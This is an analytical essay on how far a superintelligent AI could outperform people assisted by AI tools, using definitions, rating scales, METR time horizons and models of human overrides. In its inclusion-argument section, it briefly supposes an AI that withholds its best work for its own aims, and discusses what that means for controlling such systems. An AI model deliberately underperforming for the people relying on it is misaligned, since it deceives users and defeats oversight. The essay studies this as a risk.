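# Humans with AI tools compared with a superintelligent AI, and whether the gap between them can be bounded

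## What is being compared

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. People seldom do difficult work without tools. An engineer runs simulations, a historian searches catalogues, and both may now consult a general AI system. Writers who ask how far ahead a superintelligence would be often compare it with an unaided person. A further question is how large its lead could be over people who also have AI, and whether anything limits that lead.

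In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which an AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects what sounds like the opposite. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls that early results with reasoning models convinced him in mid-2023 that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". The dispute is over whether "ourselves" includes people with AI tools.

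Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that human abilities depend on the available tools, including AI. Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have more knowledge and better technology. A society that can alter the planet's climate would seem superintelligent to people without any technology. A chart that places species and machines on one rising line of intelligence therefore misplaces humans, because their position changes with their tools. In a later post in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, they concluded that progress in AI can make both sides of the comparison more capable.

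They also think society should focus on power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they believe people can still keep very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

The argument from power is not relevant to who is more capable, since a prisoner may play better chess than the warden. Only the argument from tools supports the claim about assisted people, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend it to every task. They grant that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed decides the outcome, and that a human on a chess team with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it. They expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, and they name forecasting and persuasion as two that do not. Although they have doubts about the word "intelligence",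 their thesis is a testable claim about performance on particular tasks.

### Bostrom's definition and the choice of yardstick

The contrary picture comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He distinguishes three forms, which the same group summarised in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system, and it is best at work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, much as people do things that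 other animals cannot. An older transhumanist *FAQ* illustrates the difference between speed and quality with a dog's brain, which would not become a human mind however fast it ran.

How tools help people depends on the form of superintelligence they are compared with. Humans with tools may reach the same answers as a speed superintelligence, only later. They can respond to a collective superintelligence by enlarging their own collectives, since firms and scientific fields are already collectives and can add AI systems as members. But adding members helps with some tasks more than others. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online, where a person running at ten times normal speed finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten people working in parallel finish only a little sooner than one. Tools that only speed people up or increase their number might not help at all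 against a quality superintelligence.

Bostrom thought that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the other two. If so, a strong enough collective of people and machines could eventually build a quality superintelligence. Wilks (2019) found Bostrom's claim odd, at least for an intelligence whose only advantage is speed, and nobody has shown that a collective could do this.

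Bostrom compares superintelligence with "humans", and later writers have defined that standard in incompatible ways. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, defines smarter-than-human AI against the smartest individual humans. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI's idea of superintelligence as a system more intelligent than all humans put together. By 2026 OpenAI had moved to a third standard. The policy paper that accompanies its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI", as quoted in Patheos's *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"*.

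That last definition, OpenAI's, compares the AI with people who have AI tools. An AI could satisfy Bostrom's definition but not OpenAI's if people with tools kept up with it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no AI could satisfy OpenAI's, which fits their later remark that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible depending on the definition.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks this kind of objection about definitions would also rule out comparisons that are clearly valid. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, borrows a parody from Garfinkel and colleagues (2017), *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. The parody objects that size has several dimensions, and that a person standing on top of a train is larger than either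 the person or the train. Yet a jumbo jet is larger than a human. The group concedes that comparisons among AIs, people and combinations of the two can be unclear when the parties are close, but thinks the unclear cases stop mattering when the parties are as far apart as Mozart and a tree shrew.

The parody works against the complaint that intelligence has no single scale, but less well against the argument from tools. A person on a train gains almost nothing in size but does travel at the train's speed. Only some advantages pass to the rider, so the comparison depends on which advantages of a superintelligence would pass to the people using AI, and on which AI they would be using.

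### Five kinds of help

*Assisted humans* are a person or team working with a stated set of AI tools. *AI alone* is an AI system that does the task with no human contribution during the work. *Augmentation* means that assisted humans do better than the same humans without the AI. *Synergy* means that they do better than both the humans alone and the AI alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 cases in 100 correctly, an AI 80, and the two together 76. This is augmentation without synergy, because the pair does better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor cite studies in which professionals gain modestly from AI, but those gains are augmentation, and we can't infer from them how the assisted professionals compare with the AI alone.

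"With AI" covers at least five situations, and an invented example shows how much the choice between them matters. Suppose an unaided expert scores 50 out of 100 on a task and a superintelligence scores 95. Assume for now that the expert can hand the task to a tool whenever the tool is better at it.

An expert using ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet or a statistics package, can't hand the whole task to it. The software does the calculations and the expert makes the judgements, so how much of the 45-point lead remains depends on how much of the task was calculation. This is the weakest help on the list, but it is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor assume in their boldest prediction, that trained teams of forecasters with "simple automated tools" will do about as well as any AI.

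Narrow AI, such as a chess engine, is superhuman in one domain. Non-agentic AI may be broader, but it answers questions and does not pursue goals of its own. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) raises the possibility that AI agents are not radically superior to people combined with non-agentic machines. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* proposes similar systems, which are problem-oriented, tend towards a single domain and lack a high degree of autonomy. A superintelligent AI might have no lead over a person using such a tool within the tool's domain, but it would have one on tasks that cross domains, because the person then has to decide which tool to consult and how to combine the results.

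A weaker general AI can take over the whole task. If it scores 80 on its own, the expert can score at least 80 by handing everything to it, and the superintelligence leads by at most 15. The public would be in this position if a developer kept its strongest system to itself and sold the previous one.

If the superintelligence cooperates, the expert can secure a score of 95 and the lead disappears. A different AI of equal strength gives the expert the same score without relying on the superintelligence's cooperation, but in a direct contest it secures only an even match. Because equal strength is an average, two systems with the same total may fail on different questions, so either side may be ahead on a particular one.

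The same expert on the same task is therefore up to 45 points behind, up to 15 points behind, or level. OpenAI's definition, as quoted, does not specify which AI assists the smartest humans. If they use last year's model, a modest advance might count as superintelligence, but hardly anything could count if they use the system being tested.

### The inclusion argument

What made the lead disappear in the fourth and fifth cases was the freedom to hand the task over. Narayanan and Kapoor write that human intelligence can "subsume other intelligences", and the simplest way to make that precise is an argument from inclusion, which they do not spell out themselves. A team can choose among many ways of working. One of them is *deferral*, which means accepting the AI's answer in place of its own. A team that always defers scores exactly what the AI scores. The best way of working is at least as good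 as any particular way, so

best possible team score ≥ score of the AI alone.

The argument holds even if the person knows nothing about the subject. It also applies when the team uses any other tool in place of the superintelligence, which gives the general rule behind the invented scores above. The superintelligence can outscore the best possible team by no more than it outscores the team's best tool.

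The inequality holds for the best possible team, but real teams do not always know when to defer. On questions with one right answer, let *a* be the share the AI gets right, *r* the share on which the person corrects a wrong AI answer, and *s* the share on which the person replaces a right AI answer with a wrong one. The team's share of right answers is then *a* + *r* − *s*. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 2 percent of its right answers. If the AI is right on 80 questions in 100, the reviewer corrects 10 and spoils 1.6, so the team gets 88.4 right. If the AI is right on 98, the same reviewer corrects 1 and spoils 1.96, so the team gets about 97 right. The break-even point is near 96. Once the AI improves past that point, the reviewer lowers the team's score without having changed and without any obvious sign of the harm.

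Deferral also takes time, because someone has to pass the question on and read the answer. An AI alone skips both steps. The team could save that time by giving the AI standing authority to act, but then no human would contribute during the work, and the arrangement would count as AI alone under the definition above.

The remaining difficulty is that the AI may be unavailable or have aims of its own. A team that defers to the AI gets whatever answer it gives, which may not be the best it could find. An AI that kept its best work for its own purposes would outperform a team that trusted it completely. The inclusion argument holds only if the AI tries as hard for the team as it would for itself.

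Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, controlling it becomes much more tractable. This argument is circular if the assistance comes from the same system, because people must already control that system before they can count on its help. To avoid the circularity, the help must come from simpler tools or from another AI that people have better grounds to trust. With simpler tools, the inclusion argument gives a weaker guarantee, and the case then rests on the claim that people with modest tools are already near the best possible result. With another AI of equal strength, the guarantee is as good as before, provided that such a system exists and does not share the first one's aims.

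Suppose all the conditions hold, and a team matches the superintelligence exactly by deferring to it on every question. The answers are hard to call a human achievement, because the score would be the same without the person. In a comparison of intelligence, the person only relays the AI's answers. The person may still have chosen the question and kept the right to refuse the answer, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such work, specifying tasks and overseeing systems, to make up a growing part of human jobs. A team that always defers can be enough for people to get what they want, even though its score is no evidence of human understanding, just as a patient can get well by following a good surgeon's advice without learning any surgery.

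### What a bound could limit

A *bound* here is a limit on how far one side can exceed the other, on a stated measure and under stated assumptions. The inclusion argument bounds a difference in score at zero. Other bounds could limit the superintelligence's chance of winning a contest, the delay before assisted humans reach the same result, or the resources that would make up for its advantage. Those resources might be extra pieces at the start of a game, or money, computing power or a larger team in other settings.

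A tight limit on one of these can put little or no limit on another. A side that wins 52 rounds in 100 has a small edge in score, but if the rounds are independent, it will win a match of 2,501 rounds about 98 times in 100. A team that always finds the right answer a week late has no deficit in score but may still lose every contest that has a deadline. A player who would lose nearly every game on equal terms might draw level if given one extra piece, so the gap looks very large when measured by the chance of winning and modest when measured by the handicap.

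## What "smarter" measures, and why the size of the gap depends on the scale

Two agents can be close together on one scale and far apart on another. Suppose a job has many steps, any single error ruins it, and errors on different steps are independent. If the stronger agent gets 1 percent of steps wrong and the weaker agent 2 percent, their chances of finishing the job depend on how many steps it has.

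| Steps in the job | Stronger agent finishes | Weaker agent finishes | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 point | 1.01 |
| 69 | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 2 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 0.004% | under 1 point | about 160 |

The agents differ by one percentage point on a single step and would be hard to distinguish in a short test. Over 500 steps, the stronger agent is about 160 times as likely to finish, although it too fails more than 99 times in 100. The ratio keeps growing with the length of the job, reaching about 26,000 at 1,000 steps. The difference between their success rates peaks at about 25 percentage points and then shrinks. A claim that the gap has no limit could therefore be true of the ratio but false of the difference.

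The ratio of 160 also depends on the assumption that a single error ruins the job. Suppose both agents review their work and catch and fix nine errors in ten. Their error rates fall to 0.1 and 0.2 percent, their chances of finishing a 500-step job rise to 61 and 37 percent, and the ratio drops below 2. If only the weaker agent has such a check, it finishes 37 percent of its jobs while the stronger one still finishes 0.66 percent. Ordinary tools often help people in this way. A test suite or a simulation doesn't improve an engineer's judgement, but it catches many of the mistakes.

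### Universal intelligence

The most general scale for comparing people and machines comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game or an exam. Their formula is

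Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. A human pushing buttons on a keyboard counts as an agent, so a person with a set of AI tools can count as one too. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment in the total. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

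The weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, and the expected reward in each is at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. No agent can score below 0 either, so any two agents' scores differ by at most 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected reward under these weights, and which no computer could run. The scale therefore limits how far a superintelligence could exceed assisted humans, but this limit comes entirely from the choice of units, just as an exam marked out of 100 can't separate two candidates by more than 100 marks.

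The weighting can also make a large practical advantage look tiny. Because the weights have a finite sum, the total weight of all environments above a given level of complexity approaches zero as that level rises. Two agents that do equally well in every environment below a high enough level will therefore have almost the same score, even if only one of them could run a chemistry laboratory. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because chess is only one environment with a small weight. They leave open how a human would score, but suggest that the score might not be much higher than that of some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in processing the senses.

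The order in which the scale ranks agents can also depend on the choice of reference machine, Legg and Hutter's term for the machine that runs the programs. A program's length depends on this machine. Switching to another one changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit doubles or halves a weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

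Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some such restriction the effect can be as large as the scale allows. They take AIXI as designed for one reference machine and construct an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and full reward forever after any other first action. Some reference machine puts nearly all the weight on this environment. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. By a related construction, they show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

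Leike and Hutter call these reference machines unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a reference machine natural, so the scale can't yet be defended by allowing only natural ones. Leike and Hutter describe one failed attempt at such an account, and they point out that requiring short translations to some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of intelligence as good decision-making across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. On the universal intelligence scale, then, the gap is always less than 1, but it can be unclear who is ahead.

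### Elo ratings

Chess federations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, which needs no list of environments or weights because it uses only the results of games between players. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91 percent, 800 points about 99 percent, and 1,200 points about 99.9 percent. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The rating scale has no maximum, so a lead can grow without limit even though the expected score never reaches 100 percent.

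The game itself may still impose a limit. Suppose a player draws one game in every 100 against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. No opponent can then score more than 99.5 percent against that player, which corresponds to a lead of about 920 points. The limit is much lower in a game with a lot of luck. If the weaker side wins 40 percent of games against anyone, no opponent can be more than about 70 points ahead.

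The lead also depends on what counts as one game. In the previous section's example, the side that wins 52 rounds in 100 leads by about 14 points if each round counts as a rated game, but by more than 600 if only whole matches of 2,501 rounds count.

A team of people and machines can enter a rating pool like any other player, so Elo is well suited to comparing assisted humans with AI alone. But it needs many contests with clear results, and most work doesn't consist of contests. Elo also measures only the differences between players. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction, so having twice another player's rating doesn't mean that a player is twice as good. Handicap matches express the same kind of lead as the material or time the stronger player gives up.

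### Experts with a time limit

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested a scale based on how long people have to do a task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Ngo defines a *t-AGI* as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at tasks like recognising objects and answering trivia questions, a one-hour AGI at tasks like sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at tasks like supervising large projects and making scientific discoveries. The framework limits how long the humans can work but not how much computing power the AI can use.

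To describe systems more capable than any individual, Ngo also specifies a number of people. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* humans working together on tasks for time *t*. He thinks of a superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. He doesn't think much longer periods would add a great deal, because projects that take people many years can nearly always be split into smaller tasks.

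On this scale a gap can't be unlimited in practice, because there are only about eight billion people. The label also depends only on who wins, so a system that narrowly beat all of humanity and one that beat it easily would both be (one year, eight billion)-AGIs. No one could run the test at the top of the scale either, because eight billion people have never worked together on one task.

How long a task takes is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new type of laser sensor might each take an expert a month, but an AI could be good at the first long before it could do the second. The definition also requires success only at most tasks, so a system could qualify at one month while failing at some kinds of month-long work.

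The comparison with assisted humans mainly lacks a third entry for the tools. Eight billion people are much stronger with today's AI systems than without them, and they will be stronger still with next year's. By the inclusion argument, having an equally strong AI among their tools could be enough for them to match the superintelligent AI.

### METR's task time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also measures difficulty in human working time, but it runs actual tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The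 50 percent *time horizon* is the human time at which the predicted chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than the agent's working time, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person.

If every step in the opening example takes a person one minute, the two agents have horizons of about 69 and 34 minutes. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The gap between the agents is therefore one percentage point in success rate on a single step, a factor of 160 in success rate over 500 steps, and a factor of 2 in horizon.

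A horizon has no upper limit in principle, and an infinite one wouldn't require infinite ability. One of the measure's main developers accepts, in a January note on its limitations for METR (2026), that there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite horizon. An AI that finished 60 percent of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50 percent horizon, because its success rate would never fall to one half. A person who finished 90 percent of the same tasks would still be more reliable. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore argues for comparing the AI's reliability with that of humans at each task length, so that human level means at least matching people at every duration. METR's horizon can't show whether an AI meets this standard, because it is based on the times of the people who succeeded and doesn't account for how often people fail.

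Measured horizons are also imprecise. The January note gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves would lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent, and could double their horizons at 80 percent reliability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, if as large as the spread between people, could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis. The measure is therefore much better at showing how fast AI is improving than what level any model has reached.

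Even accurate time horizons would not measure the gap in equal units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

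By 2026 the original tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A larger update followed on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring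 philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

People also disagree about how well benchmark horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI, where the horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Company data depend on which tasks staff choose to give to an AI, so they measure something different from a fixed set of tests. But they are evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of project that one can safely give to an AI.

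METR doesn't state whether the professionals who set the human times could use AI. They generally had the same instructions and "affordances" as the AI agents, meaning the same means of acting on the task. That could rule out AI help, or it could leave the matter to the rules of each task. If AI help halved the time people needed for every task, every time horizon would halve too, without any change in what the AI could do. If the help came from the model being tested, tasks it solved reliably would take people only as long as they needed to give it instructions and check the result.

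A long horizon therefore doesn't show that an AI is ahead of assisted humans. METR's January note makes a similar point about research. To work out how much an AI speeds people up, one would have to record how long they spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves when they use it for a task.

### The objection that intelligence has no single dimension

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not well defined for comparing species, let alone measurable on a single scale. The scales above give the objection some support, because Legg and Hutter get a single number by choosing weights, and METR gets one by choosing tasks. The January note reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and it puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

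The AI Futures Project replies with a parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues ask whether "human-level largeness" means human height, volume or weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. They jokingly conclude that every machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. The AI Futures Project adds the example of a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide, and asks whether it is larger or smaller than a human.

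The jumbo jet in the group's reply is an easier case because it exceeds a person on every ordinary measure of size, including length, height, width, weight and volume. One side *dominates* another on a set of tasks if it does better on every task in the set. The choice of weights then can't change the order, because the same side is ahead in every term of the weighted average. The snake is longer than a person but narrower, so neither dominates, and which is bigger depends on the measure. If a superintelligence did better than people on every cognitive task that anyone cared about, the lack of a single scale would be no reason to doubt that it was more intelligent.

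If an AI is better than a team at every task, it is ahead overall, but the size of its lead depends on how we measure it. A jumbo jet is roughly 40 times as long as a person is tall, but more than 2,000 times as heavy when empty. Similarly, if an AI scores 99 and 60 on two tasks where a team scores 98 and 20, it leads however the tasks are weighted, but its lead can be anywhere from 1 point to 40 depending on the weights. The AI Futures Project's reply therefore doesn't show how large the lead would be.

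It also assumes that the AI's abilities will be even enough for dominance, or something close to it. Suppose an AI leads a team by 10 points on each of 99 tasks and trails by 50 points on the one remaining task. With equal weights, the AI leads by 9.4 points on average, but if that one task carries more than a sixth of the total weight, the team is ahead. This exception may not matter if the task is trivial. A tree shrew is presumably better than Mozart at judging a leap between branches, but few people would give that enough weight to rank the shrew above him. But the AI's weak task could be one that all the others depend on, such as choosing which problem to work on, and its weight in practice would then be very large.

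No agent can dominate another across every possible task. Leike and Hutter prove this for the set of all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, they choose different actions at some point, and an environment can be built that rewards either choice forever and punishes the other. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by requiring superiority only in virtually all domains "of interest", but someone then has to decide which domains those are.

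Present systems fall well short of dominance even on reasonable lists of tasks. METR's November results for judgement are one example. Its earlier results were uneven even among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A weakness may disappear with the next model, so these results don't show that later systems will have similar weak spots.

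A person working with an AI can outperform the AI alone if the person is better at some of the tasks. Suppose an AI scores 95 on one task and 40 on another, while a person scores 60 and 70. If the AI does the first task and the person does the second, they score 95 and 70, which is better than either alone. Once the AI is better than the person at both tasks, dividing the work between them can't beat giving all of it to the AI.

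## When a person adds anything to a stronger machine

On questions with one right answer, the AI's error rate limits how much a person can add. If the AI is right on 95 questions in 100, the person can correct at most five answers, so the team can score at most five points higher than the AI alone. To gain any of those points, the person has to *override* the AI, replacing its answer with their own, mostly on questions it got wrong.

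### The override condition

Suppose the AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 percent of the time and the person 80 percent. Suppose their errors are independent, so the person does equally well on the questions the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one is right. Only the person is right on 4 percent of all questions (0.80 × 0.05), and only the AI is right on 19 percent (0.95 × 0.20).

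Someone who overrode the AI at every disagreement would correct its errors in 4 percent of cases but replace its right answers with wrong ones in 19 percent, so the team would score 80 percent, the same as the person alone. If they overrode it only when it was wrong, the team would score 99 percent. The team can't get the last 1 percent right because the person and the AI are both wrong in those cases.

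Most people will fall somewhere in between. Among the disagreements, let *p* be the chance that the person overrides the AI when it is wrong, and *q* the chance that they override it when it is right. The team gains 0.04*p* − 0.19*q*, which is positive only if *p*/*q* is above 0.19/0.04, or 4.75. Overrides must be more than 4.75 times likelier when the AI is wrong than when it is right. If the AI's accuracy is *a* and the person's is *h*, the general condition is

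*p*/*q* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] ÷ [*h*/(1 − *h*)].

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the person can rescue 0.8 percent of cases and spoil 19.8 percent, and the required ratio rises to 24.75. If the person is more accurate than the AI, the required ratio is below 1, and even overriding at random raises the score.

How well people can meet the condition depends on whether they know which of their answers are good. Suppose a person is 99 percent accurate on a fifth of the questions and about 75 percent accurate on the rest, which still averages about 80 percent, and can tell the two kinds apart. If the AI is 95 percent accurate on both kinds and the person overrides it only on the first, the team scores 95.8 percent. If the AI is 99 percent accurate on both, the same policy does no better than the AI alone, and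 if the AI is more accurate still, the policy does worse.

The AI's own confidence can help too. Suppose its average of 95 percent comes from 99 percent accuracy on nine tenths of the questions and 59 percent on the remaining tenth, and it reports which questions are in each group. Handing the doubtful tenth to the person raises the team's accuracy to 97.1 percent. In both examples, the team gains because the person is the better judge on some questions and the team can identify those questions. Otherwise, a team that only picks between the two answers does best by always choosing the AI's.

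### Errors in common

People and AI systems may find the same questions hard. The next table keeps the accuracies at 95 and 80 percent but varies how many of the AI's errors the person also makes. The middle columns show what happens if the person overrides the AI whenever they disagree.

| Share of the AI's errors that the person also makes | Cases rescued | Cases spoiled | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
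| None | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| 20% (independent errors) | 4% | 19% | 4.75 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 17.5% | 7 |
| 80% | 1% | 16% | 16 |
| All | 0% | 15% | no ratio is enough |

Shared errors reduce the number of AI mistakes a person can correct much faster than the number of correct answers they can spoil. A person who makes all of the AI's mistakes, plus some of their own, cannot improve on its results, however well they judge when to override it. Even in the most favourable case, where the person is right every time the AI is wrong, overrides help overall only if they are more than four times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

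### The two thresholds for synergy

People also misjudge how much an AI's opinion adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that each see part of a common pool of evidence and use it to estimate an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

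In the model, the strength of evidence is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The background knowledge that everyone starts with has precision τ₀, the person's evidence has precision τ_H, and the AI's evidence has precision τ_A. The average squared error is then 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone.

The person in the model makes a mistake called correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's estimate as if it came from entirely separate evidence. If a doctor and an AI have both read the same X-ray, the doctor takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and in effect counts the X-ray twice. The assisted person's average squared error is

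1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term would be the whole error if the evidence really were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

Comparing the three errors gives two thresholds for the AI's strength. The assisted person does better than the person alone only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

The AI alone does better than the assisted person if

(τ₀ + τ_A)(2f − 1) > τ_H,

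where f = λτ_A/τ_H is the share of the person's evidence that the AI also has. Amin and colleagues give the second threshold as the solution of a quadratic equation, which is equivalent. Synergy exists only between the two. Below the first threshold, double counting does more harm than the AI's new evidence does good. Above the second, the AI's estimate is already so good that the person's double counting makes it worse.

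The table shows the thresholds when background knowledge and the person's evidence both have a precision of 1.

| Overlap | The AI helps the person once its strength passes | The AI does better alone once its strength passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 0.85 | never | 1 |

Both thresholds matter only at intermediate overlap, between 0.5 and 0.75 in this example. Below 0.5, even a weak AI helps, so only the upper threshold remains. Above 0.75, synergy never occurs, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone when the two are equally strong.

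Amin and colleagues conclude that an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with a person who keeps making this mistake. This assumes that the overlap stays the same as the AI gets stronger. By the second condition above, the AI can do better alone only if it has more than half of the person's evidence. A doctor who relies mainly on a physical examination whose findings the AI doesn't have could therefore keep improving the estimates of an AI of any strength, despite the double counting. Cameras and sensors could end that advantage by giving the AI the same evidence.

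A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never make the AI's estimate worse. The precision of the combined estimate would be τ₀ + τ_A + (1 − f)τ_H, so the person would add only the evidence that the AI lacks, and nothing if the AI already has all of it. That addition stays the same size as the AI improves. If the AI lacks half of the person's evidence, this person reduces the squared error by 20 percent when the two are equally strong, but by only about 0.5 percent when the AI is 100 times as strong.

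A little separate evidence can matter a lot when an action requires a certain level of confidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's opinion is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, it is 83.1 percent. The second flag might therefore provide enough confidence to begin treatment when one alone would not.

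An AI in this model becomes stronger by taking in more evidence. A superintelligence might also draw better conclusions from the same evidence. In that case, knowing that a person has that evidence would not help much in predicting what they could contribute.

### How far behind a useful partner can be

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how often people and machines go wrong together. They had 145 people and five types of image classifier sort the same distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. They then used a statistical model, trained on images with known answers, to combine the answers of two people, two machines, or one of each. The correlation between human and machine judgements was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

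A person and a machine differed more in their judgements than two people or two machines did, so a mixed pair could beat a pair of the same kind, but only within a "relatively narrow band" of accuracy differences. As a rough estimate from the study's formula and typical correlations, if a person sorts 80 percent of the images correctly, a machine can be up to about 96 percent accurate before pairing it with a second machine would help more than pairing it with the person. The band would be wider if human and machine judgements were uncorrelated, but it would still have limits.

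For a pair made up of a person and a machine, beating two machines is a harder test than synergy, which only requires beating one. An ideal statistical combination shouldn't do worse than the machine alone, by the inclusion argument. But the harder test is the relevant one for anyone choosing a partner for an AI, since a second AI is usually an option. The combination also needed information about when to trust each side. On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 74.8 percent of the time when the model combining their answers used both sides' confidence and typical errors, and 63.6 percent when it used neither.

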